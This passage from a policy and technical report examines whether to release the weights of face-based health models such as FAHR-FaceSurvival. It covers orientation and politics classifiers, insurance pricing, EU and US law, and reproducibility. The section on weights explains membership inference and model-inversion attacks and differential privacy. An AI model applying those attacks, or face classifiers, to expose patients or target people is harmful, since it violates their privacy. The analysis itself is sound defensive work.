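The photographs modestly improved predictions of facts that would interest an insurer. The AUC for body fitness rose from 0.61 with demographics alone to 0.68. For smoking too much, adding the networks' output to demographics and simple face measurements raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.59. For sexual orientation, simple face measurements raised it from 0.63 to 0.65.

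One of the largest gains was in predicting whether someone had answered the survey in an iPhone's browser, which has no obvious connection to faces. The AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.85. Tkachenko and Jedidi suspect that the networks picked up traces left by the phone's camera or its image processing. Phone ownership is correlated with other facts about people, so a model can appear to infer those facts from a face when it is partly using traces of the camera. The researchers think their results are probably a lower bound, since a company could use far more data and several pictures of each person. They also caution that security cameras may reveal less than selfies do.

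### Sexual orientation and politics

The megastudy's small gain for sexual orientation contrasts with a much more famous result. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published a study in which a program picked the gay person from a pair of people, one gay and one straight, using their photographs. With one photograph of each person, it was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five, it was right 91% and 83% of the time. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. The photographs came from a US dating website, and everyone in them was white.

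Wang and Kosinski trained a classifier on embeddings from an existing recognition network instead of building a special network, which matters for decisions about release. In their *Author Note*, a reply to critics, they stress that ordinary recognition software therefore already contains the information, and that others can extract it fairly easily.

Leuner repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating websites, of people from many countries. The program was right for 68% of pairs of men and 77% of pairs of women. This confirms that dating photographs carry information about orientation, but the details did not replicate well. Women were now easier to classify than men. The outline of the face, among the best clues in the original study, was among the worst in Leuner's. If the programs had found a stable anatomical difference, the two studies should have agreed better on where in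 the face it lies.

Face-analysis models have also been used to predict political views. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, applied an open-source recognition network to profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given one liberal and one conservative, the method correctly identified the conservative 72% of the time in the largest sample, compared with about 55% for human judges. When both people had the same age, gender and ethnicity, accuracy averaged about 69% across the samples. Predictions based on a 100-item personality questionnaire were 66% accurate.

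When a network predicts political views from profile pictures, it is unclear what in the pictures it is responding to. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, a follow-up, points out that earlier studies had not used heat maps to check which parts of a photograph drove the predictions. In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) tried to remove the influence of clothing, grooming and expression. They used portraits of 591 people, mostly young adults recruited at a private university, who wore identical black T-shirts and had removed make-up and jewellery, shaved off facial hair, tied back their hair and relaxed their faces.

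After the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, the model's predictions still correlated with political orientation at 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Human raters did about as well, at 0.21. When the researchers applied the model to photographs of 3,401 politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.13, or under 2% of the variation. This is good evidence that the face itself carries a weak political signal.

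### The charge of physiognomy

Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the face, became popular in Europe after Johann Kaspar Lavater's essays at the end of the eighteenth century, according to *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*. A hundred years later, British teachers received guidance on picking out "feeble-minded" children by their appearance. Critics of face-based inference think machine learning has revived this practice.

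The most detailed criticism of the orientation study is *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by the Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and the Princeton psychologist Todorov. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about how they present themselves. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women, and gay men wore glasses more often than straight men and were happier with how they looked in them. Straight men were more likely to work outdoors, which could explain why their faces looked darker in Wang and Kosinski's composite pictures.

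The critics then built a predictor that used no photographs. Given pairs of women, one straight and one lesbian, it guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and chose at random if both or neither did. It was right for 63% of pairs, and adding six more questions about things such as hair length and lipstick raised this to 70%. Camera angle could explain the apparent differences in bone structure, since a selfie taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. The network's output was supposed to be unaffected by such things, but another researcher found that it could be used to tell which way the head was turned in all 576 test images.

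| What the prediction used | Correct pairs, men | Correct pairs, women |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph, human judges (Wang and Kosinski) | 61% | 54% |
| One photograph, recognition network (Wang and Kosinski) | 81% | 71% |
| One photograph, recognition network (Leuner) | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of facial features only (Leuner) | 62% | 72% |
| One photograph blurred to 25 coloured squares (Leuner) | 63% | 72% |
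| Seven yes-or-no questions, no photograph (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) | not given | 70% |

The blurred pictures are the strongest evidence for the critics' explanation. A five-by-five grid shows no jaw or nose, only patches of colour and brightness, yet it predicted orientation as well as the measured geometry of the face did. Make-up, lighting or the type of phone could all produce such patches. Leuner found some evidence against this explanation. The programs gave each of three people the same label before and after they changed their glasses, make-up, facial hair and pose, and they still worked when Leuner balanced facial hair and glasses between gay and straight men. But the test of changed appearance used only six photographs, taken in similar light against similar backgrounds. The critics' explanation probably explains much of the accuracy for orientation, but the laboratory portraits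 show that it cannot explain all of the accuracy for politics.

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) want lawmakers to abolish physiognomic AI, which they define as software that infers a person's body composition, protected status, character, capabilities or future social outcomes from physical or behavioural characteristics. They also describe such systems as no better at prediction than random number generators, which is too strong given the results above. Their definition plainly covers a selfie tool that estimates body mass index for an insurance enquiry. It is less clear whether it covers a model that gives a cancer prognosis, and this may depend on who is using the model. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, call the revived physiognomy "ML-laundered junk science" and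 trace how unsound research leads to social harm.

Kosinski and Wang reply that they published to warn the people at risk, who did not know about these methods, while companies and governments already did. They cite an earlier warning as a success, since Facebook stopped showing "Likes" publicly by default within weeks of a 2013 paper in which Kosinski showed that they reveal intimate traits. They add that it would not be reassuring if the models relied on grooming, because many people choose their style without thinking about it and would have to change how they live to hide. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that the privacy concerns remain, though they blame mass surveillance more than AI. Leuner reports Todorov's further objection that merely discussing such tools may encourage repressive governments to try them, even if they do not work.

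The warning is a reasonable defence of publishing a finding, but a weaker defence of releasing model weights. Wang and Kosinski say they used only off-the-shelf tools and standard methods to avoid giving an advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy. A group that publishes a new and better model cannot say that unless equivalent models are already available.

### Why a wrong model can pay, and a right one can hurt

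Low accuracy does not protect people, because an insurer might still pay for a face model that is usually wrong about the people it flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people apply for life insurance and that 1% of them, 100 people, are seriously ill without the insurer's knowledge. The insurer's model flags 80% of the ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the healthy (its specificity). It therefore flags 80 ill people and 990 healthy ones. Only about 7% of the 1,070 people flagged are ill, but that is still well above the 1% rate among all applicants.

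These figures assume a more accurate model than FAHR-FaceSurvival. They imply an AUC of at least 0.85, while FAHR-FaceSurvival had a C-index of 0.72 in its Boston test group. The share of flagged people who are ill is low because serious illness is rare among the applicants. More than half of the Boston patients with the highest survival-risk scores died within 90 days, but they were already receiving radiotherapy for cancer. The same score would indicate a much lower risk of death in someone applying for a mortgage or a job.

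The flag is therefore wrong about more than nine in ten of the people it marks. The insurer can still profit from it by pricing groups rather than individuals. Suppose that each ill applicant will cost $100,000 in claims and each healthy one nothing. Without the model, the insurer has to charge everyone $1,000 to break even. With it, the break-even price is about $7,480 for flagged applicants and $224 for the rest. The insurer can offer the unflagged majority $500, take customers from its competitors and make money on them. If the flagged applicants pay their break-even price, the 990 healthy people among them pay about $7.4 million towards the claims of those who are ill.

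An employer with many more applicants than vacancies has even less reason to worry about the mistakes, because it can reject all 1,070 flagged people and still fill every post.

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) criticise the sexual orientation classifier in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*. In Leuner's summary, they argue that because gay people are a minority, a classifier would have to be very accurate to be useful in the general population. Kosinski and Wang answer with an example in which 70 of 1,000 men are gay and the classifier has an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men it ranks as most likely to be gay, 47 are, and of the top ten, nine are. Someone looking for a few victims can therefore pick them from the top of the list with few errors, even though the classifier would make many errors across a whole population.

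A worthless model would flag ill and healthy people at the same rate, so the insurer would gain nothing from it. If the insurer trusted it anyway, the flagged applicants would still pay more or go without cover. A perfect model would flag exactly the 100 applicants who are ill. The insurer could then sell cover to everyone else for almost nothing, but would have to charge each ill person $100,000 for a policy that pays out $100,000. As the model improves, fewer healthy people are overcharged or refused cover, but more ill people become unable to buy insurance.

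## What does the law already forbid, and are the weights themselves personal data?

European Union law bans software that infers people's politics or sexual orientation from their faces, but not software that infers health. Life insurers in the United States have even more freedom. Most of these rules apply to a model's users, so they do little to stop a developer from publishing its weights. Privacy law may do more, because the weights of a model trained on patient data could reveal who the patients were.

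### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and attaches conditions to a longer list of "high-risk" uses. The original bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

Several prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act can apply to face analysis, and two restrict what software may infer about a person from a face. Article 5(1)(g), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans systems that use individuals' biometric data to work out their race, sexual orientation or sex life, what they believe about religion, philosophy or politics, or whether they belong to a trade union. A shop in the EU therefore could not use cameras to sort its customers by race, and the police could not use a classifier to infer people's sexual orientation. The list does not include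 health or age, and the ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired image collections. A research group can therefore probably label its test photographs by race to check whether a model works equally well for everyone.

Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who scored the mood of interview candidates would probably break this rule, but one who estimated their life expectancy would not, because life expectancy is not an emotion.

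### High-risk uses

The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers several of the misuses that people fear from face-based health models.

| Entry in Annex III | Use | Does it cover a face-based health model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Identifying people remotely by their biometric data | Only if someone adapts the model to match faces |
| 1(b) | Categorising people by sensitive or protected traits inferred from biometric data | Probably, if the model infers health; doubtful for age alone |
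| 4(a) | Recruiting or selecting staff | Yes, if an employer uses it on applicants |
| 4(b) | Decisions on promotion, dismissal or tasks, and monitoring of staff | Yes, if an employer uses it on existing staff |
| 5(c) | Assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | Yes |

The doubt about age comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft ties entry 1(b) to the traits specially protected under Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which include health but not age. A model sold as an age estimator might therefore fall outside the entry, while the same model sold as a measure of biological ageing might fall within it.

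A "high-risk" system can still be legal, but its provider (whoever puts it on the market or into service under their own name) has to assess the risks and make sure it is accurate enough for its purpose. An insurer that met these conditions could charge people more because of their faces.

Under the draft guidelines, an insurer can't avoid the classification by having an underwriter approve each price, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. Splitting the work between a face model and a separate pricing model wouldn't avoid it either, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never ones that profile people. Profiling includes any automated evaluation of a person's health, so a face-based health score would not be exempt.

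However, the classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. A hospital group that releases weights for research has not built an insurance pricing system. If an insurer turns the model into one, the insurer becomes the provider and takes on the duties. In principle, the original provider of an AI system must then help with documents and technical access. Under the 2026 amendments, it is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have a good reason to include such a notice, but it does not protect the people in the photographs.

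### The new dates

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendments left in place every rule that already applied. They also added bans covering sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, neither of which affects the models discussed here.

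The 16-month delay could permanently exempt some systems, because a high-risk system already on the market or in use on 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030, but private insurers have none. A life insurer that introduced face-based pricing in November 2027 and didn't significantly change the design could keep using it without ever meeting the high-risk requirements.

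The Commission's interpretation may also change. Consultation on its draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, and the final guidelines were due by the end of the year (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*). Hadjistyllis (2026), writing for the European actuaries' association in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, notes that the guidelines will settle whether the Act covers life and health insurers' pricing models. That question is harder for traditional statistical formulas than for neural networks, which plainly count as AI, so a face-based pricing model is unlikely to fall outside the Act on this ground.

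### Research, open source and private use

The AI Act does not cover systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Under *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), research aimed at a product is also outside the Act until the product goes on the market or into service. But a system made for another purpose stays under the Act even when a researcher uses it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

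*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act covers far more research than the AI community realises and exposes researchers to serious liability. For FAHR-Face, the risk seems to depend on the activity. A laboratory that uses the weights to test the survival finding on its own patients looks exempt. The public website that emails people an age estimate would be harder to defend as pure research if the hospital offered it in Europe, because visitors receive a service. The hospital's patents and its proposal to build the models into patient apps also make it harder to argue that the models are solely for research. Restricted release fits the research exemption better than open release, because the developer can show that every recipient is a researcher.

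A separate exemption covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but it does not apply to high-risk systems or to the uses that Article 5 bans. A non-commercial licence like the one AIM-Harvard chose for the FAHR-Face weights would not normally count as open source anyway.

A file of weights alone may not be an AI system. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) points out that the AI Act treats models as components, which become systems only when someone adds parts such as a user interface. The high-risk rules apply to systems, so a developer who posts only the weights may have few duties under them. A developer who also posts a script that scores a folder of photographs comes closer to supplying a system.

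The Act also imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone who ran a survival model on a former partner's photograph at home would not break it. If they posted the score online, they would probably be accountable under the GDPR, which has a similar exemption for household activities that does not cover making someone's data public.

### Where US law leaves life insurance

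The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Several narrower laws each cover part of the problem.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. Marshalkin puts the damages at $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. The act excludes photographs, but courts have consistently applied it to companies that extract facial measurements from photographs, whatever the purpose. An employer who ran applicants' pictures through a face model without asking would take a serious legal risk. The act does not cover information that a health care provider captures from a patient, and it exempts financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which generally include insurers.

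The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits health insurers and most employers from using genetic tests or family medical history against people. It does not apply to life insurance. A photograph is neither a genetic test nor family medical history, so a face score would probably fall outside the law even if it partly reflected inherited traits.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids most employers from giving applicants a medical examination before a job offer, and a test that tries to detect illness from a face looks very much like one. The Act also protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to be impaired. This matters because most of the people such a test flags may be healthy. However, the Act lets insurers classify risks in accordance with state law.

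Health insurers face the tightest limits. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, they can vary the price of an individual or small-group plan only by age, location, tobacco use and the number of people covered, so they cannot charge someone more for looking ill.

These laws leave a gap for life insurance. State rules generally let life insurers charge people different prices if the differences reflect real differences in risk, so an accurate prediction of death can justify a higher price. Some states have stricter rules. A 2021 Colorado law, for example, forbids insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected traits. An insurer that used FAHR-FaceSurvival would struggle to show that it complied, because the Boston data provide so little information about Hispanic patients.

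### A hospital, an employer and an insurer

Suppose a hospital in Lyon photographs its cancer patients to test whether the survival score predicts how long they live. The AI Act's research exemption should cover the study. The photographs and scores are health data, so the GDPR requires the patients' explicit consent or another recognised ground, such as the provisions for scientific research. A hospital in Chicago running the same study would need approval from an ethics board, but the Illinois act would probably not apply because it has an exception for patients. If either hospital began using the score to choose treatments, that use would no longer be research, and the rules for medical devices would apply.

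An employer might run the same model on job applicants' profile pictures. In the EU this is not one of the banned practices, and the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, but the GDPR already applies. The employer would be creating health data about the applicants, and it could hardly rely on their consent, because someone who needs a job is not free to refuse. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act would probably make the practice illegal. The main difficulty in both places is enforcement, since an applicant who receives a standard rejection has no way to know that a model scored their face.

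A life insurer has the most legal freedom. In the EU it could ask applicants for a selfie and their explicit consent, then use the result to set prices, subject to the high-risk rules once they apply. It could not lawfully take the photographs from social media. The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data that a person has plainly made public, but the EU's Court of Justice, which the EDPB cites on this point, asks whether the person explicitly intended to make that data accessible to everyone. Someone who posts a holiday photograph does not intend to publish an estimate of when they will die. In most of the United States, an insurer could reasonably argue that it may use even photographs copied from social media.

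The law restrains misuse by US life insurers and private persons least, so the case for keeping the weights from them is strongest. The case is weaker for US health insurers, who could not lawfully use the score to set most prices.

### Does estimating age process biometric data?

Marshalkin argues that age estimators fall outside the GDPR's special rules for biometric data. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they "allow or confirm" the unique identification of a person. An age estimator computes an embedding, uses it for a few milliseconds and discards it. Marshalkin reasons that if nobody can identify a person from that embedding, it is not biometric data.

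US federal guidelines for checking identity allow a system to mistake one pair of strangers in 10,000 for the same person and recommend that it miss fewer than 5% of genuine pairs. At that false-match rate, every age estimator in the matching tests described earlier missed at least 63% of genuine pairs, even on the easiest test. This is convincing evidence that the tested models, in their current form, cannot identify people.

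The main objection is that someone who holds the weights can change the model. Marshalkin demonstrated this by training an extra module on a frozen age estimator, but the modified model still missed 17% of genuine pairs at the strict setting on the easiest test and 91% on photographs taken decades apart. Marshalkin also replies that the objection would apply to every photograph, since each contains the information needed to recognise someone, yet the GDPR does not treat photographs as biometric data until someone processes them with technical means that allow identification.

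That is a good answer for a company that runs an age-checking service and keeps the model to itself. It is less reassuring for a released model, because the recipients decide what further processing to do. The 14 tested models also did not include FaceAge. It falls between an ordinary age estimator and one built on a frozen recognition backbone, because its developers left about a third of the original recognition layers unchanged. Anyone could run the same tests on FaceAge, since its weights are public.

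The dispute also matters less than it seems to, and a developer of a model that predicts illness would gain little from winning it. The AI Act's definition of biometric data does not mention identification, and the European Commission states in its draft that this is deliberate. The Illinois act covers face geometry. The GDPR protects health data whether or not they are biometric. In July 2025 France's privacy regulator rejected age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops as "neither necessary nor proportionate" without settling what kind of data they processed.

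### How weights can betray the people behind them

All of this concerns the people whose photographs are analysed by a finished model. The people whose photographs were used to train it have a separate interest, because a network usually fits its training examples a little better than new ones.

Membership inference exploits that difference to work out whether a particular photograph was in the training set. Suppose that an attacker has the weights of an age model, a photograph of a woman and her true age. The attacker runs the photograph through the model and measures the error. A tiny error is suspicious, but some faces are simply easy. A careful attacker therefore trains many similar models, half of them with the photograph and half without, and records the error each time. The attacker can then calculate a likelihood ratio:

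Λ = *p*(error | photograph in the training set) / *p*(error | photograph not in the training set)

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the woman's photograph was in the training set. Carlini and colleagues developed this approach in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), which the EDPB cites. They argue that an attack's average accuracy is a poor measure of its danger, and that researchers should instead count how many members it finds while raising very few false alarms.

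In an invented example, an attacker tests 10,000 photographs, 100 of which were in the training set. The attack finds only 10% of the training photographs but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, so it flags 10 training photographs and about 10 others. It misses 90 training photographs, but each photograph it flags has about an even chance of having been in the training set.

It is unclear how well this would work on FAHR-FaceSurvival. The model was trained on only 34,389 photographs, and large networks tend to memorise more when they have fewer examples. But its training compared patients with one another, so an attacker would need to know how long the person had lived and guess at the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues, whom the EDPB also cites, argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that nobody can establish the false-alarm rate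 of such attacks reliably enough for them to count as proof. A relative or an employer may still act on a suspicion, even if it would not convince a court.

In reconstruction, also called model inversion, an attacker tries to recover a face from the model's training data. The attacker starts with a blank or average picture, runs it through the model, and adjusts the pixels step by step until the model responds strongly. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart showed in 2015 that this could produce a recognisable face from a small recognition model, given only the person's name. Zhang, Jia and colleagues improved the method in *The Secret Revealer* (2020) by using a second network to keep the picture looking like a real face.

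Both attacks exploited models that had a separate output for each person. FAHR-FaceSurvival has a single output for thousands of patients, the risk score. The same procedure would probably yield a generic face that the model scores as high-risk, rather than any patient's face. Membership inference therefore seems the more serious threat to this model, though someone could invent a better reconstruction method after the weights were released.

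Developers can limit both attacks through differential privacy, which means adding random noise during training so that no single person has much influence on the weights. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ by one person. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

*P*[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × *P*[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

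Here ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses, and smaller values give more privacy. Under this definition, the share of members that a membership inference attack can find is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% finds at most about 0.27% of the members, compared with 10% in the example above. The noise also makes the model less accurate, which is a real drawback when the training set is so small.

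### When a model counts as anonymous

The Irish privacy regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. In its December 2024 opinion, the board answered that it depends on the model. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it.

A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone will extract their personal data directly from the weights or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, by querying the model. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model, is reasonably likely to use.

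The developer must supply the evidence. The board suggests that regulators look at how the developer chose and reduced the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks in testing. Passing those tests is evidence only about the attacks tested. If the documents do not show that the developer took effective measures, a regulator can conclude the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule.

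The board's opinion lists limits on access among the circumstances that affect the risk, and notes that a regulator might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use. A public model is open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods. A model held by a few vetted laboratories, each bound by a data use agreement not to attack it or pass it on, falls between these two cases. The same weights could therefore count as anonymous under restricted release but as personal data after open publication. A licence that allowed recipients to share the file, like the one on the FAHR-Face repository in May 2026, would undo most of this legal advantage.

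### Patients and public photographs

Revealing that someone's photograph was in a training set can be harmless or serious, depending on where the set came from. Anyone who proved that a man's face was in WebFace260M, the web collection used to train FAHR-Face, would learn only that his picture had been online. But FAHR-FaceSurvival was trained on photographs of Boston radiotherapy patients, so proof that his face was among them would reveal that he had almost certainly had cancer and roughly where he was treated.

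A successful attack on the weights would expose the patients even if the hospital had used the same photographs to train a harmless model, such as one that estimated eye colour. A developer may therefore have good reason to restrict a model trained on patients' photographs even if nobody could misuse its predictions. The ethics board had waived the consent requirement for the Boston patients, so they never had a chance to weigh this risk.

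Public photographs also raise legal problems. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from pictures on the web, more than €90 million in total, according to Marshalkin. If a model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer obtained the training data illegally. A laboratory in Lyon should therefore ask how the developer obtained the 40 million web pictures as well as the patients' data.

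US medical privacy law is less developed on this point. Under the federal HIPAA rules, a hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes a fixed list of identifiers, including full-face photographs. The rules do not mention the weights of a model trained on such photographs. A cautious hospital could instead ask a statistical expert to certify that the risk of identification is very small, which the rules also allow. The expert would have to run much the same attacks that the EDPB describes.

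If the weights count as personal data under the GDPR, the people in the training set have rights over them, which can include the right to object or to demand deletion. A developer who knows which laboratories hold the weights can forward such a request to each of them. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer knows everyone who has a copy.

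## What does science lose when the weights are withheld?

An outside laboratory without a model's weights cannot test that model and can only build and test a similar one. This problem does not arise for FaceAge, because anyone can download its weights. It is most serious for FAHR-FaceSurvival, because the photographs behind it are private and its developers had not clearly promised to release the weights.

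### What outsiders can do only with the weights

Some of the tests in the FAHR-Face preprint used public photographs, so anyone with the weights could rerun them and should get the same numbers. Haugg and colleagues measured the age model's accuracy on APPA-REAL, a public set of 7,591 photographs, and its stability on three smaller public sets. Outside researchers could not rerun the tests on patients even with the weights, because those photographs are private.

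FAHR-FaceAge's developers benefited from another research group's weights when they ran 14 of its age estimators on the same photographs as their own model. On APPA-REAL, the best of these had an average error of 5.5 years, against 5.1 for FAHR-FaceAge. The worst was off by an average of 63.7 years, an error so large that the network probably received photographs in a form it was not built for. A careless outsider could make a sound model look bad in this way, so a developer who releases weights should also release the code that prepares the photographs.

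A hospital that has the weights can also test a model on its own patients' images without sending them elsewhere. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) describes a shared collection of breast-cancer models built for this purpose. The software sets up each model automatically, runs it on a data set the user chooses and calculates the usual measures of diagnostic accuracy.

A hospital that wanted to test FAHR-FaceSurvival would need two more numbers besides the weights. The network's raw output has no fixed range, so Haugg and colleagues rescaled it separately for each group of patients:

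score = (raw output − lowest raw output in the group) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose raw outputs in Boston run from −2 to 6. A patient with a raw output of 4 scores 0.75. In a hospital where outputs run from −2 to 4, the same patient would score 1. The published cut-offs therefore can't be applied to a single new patient unless the developers also supply the Boston minimum and maximum. The rescaling may also explain part of the difference between the Boston and Dutch hazard ratios, since a 0.1 rise in score may represent different changes in raw output in the two places.

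### Looking for shortcuts

A network sometimes learns a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training photographs but has nothing to do with the patient's body. In *Deep-learning analysis suggests a facial image signal associated with low muscle mass*, Fuchs, Abdulnazar and colleagues (2026) are unusually frank about looking for shortcuts in their own models. They worked with face photographs of 255 people at the Medical University of Graz, many with liver disease, and trained networks to identify those with low muscle mass. Staff took every picture from the front against a uniform background.

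The researchers then used Grad-CAM, a method that traces a network's output back to the parts of the image that influenced it, and altered parts of the pictures to see how the output changed. The networks used the face but also depended substantially on the edges of the picture and on things other than the face. A simple model that used no photographs, only age, sex, body mass index, disease group and the type of scan used to measure muscle, did better than the first set of face models.

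Testing a model with altered pictures requires only a way to run it, but Grad-CAM requires the weights. Haugg and colleagues did a related analysis of FAHR-FaceSurvival and concluded that the model relies on the area below the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Their maps divide each face into a grid of only seven by seven squares, and the published maps are averages over thousands of patients. If the model used something in the corner of the picture for one patient in twenty, the average would hardly show it.

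Glasses also rest on the part of the face that the maps highlight, and the preprint describes no test of whether they affect the score. The camera is another possible shortcut. The Boston photographs come from one large medical centre and four community clinics, and were taken over 15 years in which survival improved. A network could therefore learn to associate older cameras with a higher chance of death. The developers adjusted for the period of treatment, but only by splitting it into two halves. An outsider with the weights could blank out glasses and corners, or imitate an older camera, and see how much the scores changed.

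### Why the training code is not enough

A university group could retrain the backbone and the age model from the public code and photographs. The developers trained the backbone on one workstation with a professional graphics card, starting from a public model by Facebook's AI researchers.

Without the survival model's weights, a laboratory would have to use the code to train a new model on its own patients' data. If the new model performed poorly, that would not show whether the original finding was wrong.

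Even someone with the Boston photographs would not get exactly the same network. The training program compares patients in random batches of 32 and adjusts the weights after each batch, so the order of the patients affects the result. Small settings also matter, and researchers lose track of them. Fuchs and colleagues could not recover the random seeds, the software versions or the exact rule for stopping the training of their first models.

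A second investigator rebuilt the system by writing new software and training new networks on the same photographs. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of ill and healthy people correctly identified, was 0.72, almost the same as the best original model's 0.71. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on one programmer's choices. But the second investigator had the photographs, and nobody outside Mass General Brigham could do the same for FAHR-FaceSurvival.

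### Does a smile change the answer?

Outsiders could settle a disagreement about the age model's consistency if they had the weights. In Mass General Brigham's press release of 19 October 2026, Raymond Mak said FAHR-FaceAge was surprisingly consistent across pose, lighting, facial expression and makeup. On the same day, Miroslaw Bober told the Science Media Centre that smiling or a change of lighting altered the estimate by around two years on average, and by considerably more in some cases.

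Mak's and Bober's claims both fit the same data. Suppose the model's age estimate rises by three years when one person smiles and falls by three years when another does. The average change is zero, but the average size of the change is three years. The preprint reports both kinds of average, and Mak's claim fits the first while Bober's fits the second.

| What differed between the two photographs | Pairs | Average change (years) | Average size of change (years) |
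|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned 22.5° to the left | 200 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Head turned 22.5° to the right | 200 | 0.55 | 1.17 |
| Smile | 200 | 0.79 | 2.19 |
| Lighting | 181 | 0.55 | 2.35 |
| Nose surgery | 174 | 1.11 | 3.13 |
| Makeup | 26 | 1.09 | 4.37 |
| Facelift | 96 | −0.40 | 4.53 |

In a study of thousands of patients, the average change matters more because individual errors in both directions largely cancel out, but for one patient, the size of the change matters. If someone's age is overestimated by three years from a neutral photograph, a smile that added the typical 2.2 years would push the error past the study's five-year threshold. Tracking one person over time is even more sensitive to such changes. If two photographs are taken six months apart and the person smiles only in the second, a shift of 2.2 years would look like 4.4 extra years of ageing per year. Bober is therefore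 right that claims about tracking are premature.

The evidence on makeup is weak because there are only 26 pairs and the results vary widely. The data are compatible with makeup lowering the average age estimate by 1.5 years or raising it by 3.5 years.

Some of the preprint's figures are also hard to reconcile. For the head turned to the right, the average change was 0.55 years, with a spread (apparently a standard deviation) of 1.65 years. The standard error is then 1.65/√200, or about 0.12 years, so the average change is 4.7 times its standard error. That would normally be overwhelming evidence of a real shift, but Haugg and colleagues report no significant difference. Yet they report a highly significant difference for nose surgery, where the ratio is only 3.5. Their test compares ranks instead of averages, so it can disagree with this ratio when a few people shift a lot, but such a large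 disagreement is odd.

An outside group would need the FAHR-FaceAge weights, the cropping code and the public photographs to settle these points. It could then count how many people cross the five-year line when they smile. To learn whether this matters for patients, a hospital would have to photograph several hundred of them twice on the same day and track their survival.

The gap is larger for the survival model, because the preprint's robustness tests cover only the age model. As 虎嗅网 points out, the shifts in estimated age do not mean that the risk score shifts equally. The score might be more or less stable than the age estimate. Researchers could test this on the same public photographs, but only if they had the survival model's weights.

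### Does the age measure work for Black patients?

Bober also pointed out that the gap between estimated and actual age was not significantly associated with survival among Black patients after adjustment for other factors. The preprint's abstract describes both models as generalising across race, but its text states that the age gap separated White and Asian patients by risk better than Black and Hispanic patients. The survival score, by contrast, was associated with survival among Black patients, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.27 for each 0.1 rise, compared with 1.18 for White patients.

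A result that is not significant may mean that there is no effect, or that there were too few patients to detect one. A standard formula gives the number of deaths a study needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a given hazard ratio HR:

deaths = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)(ln HR)²]

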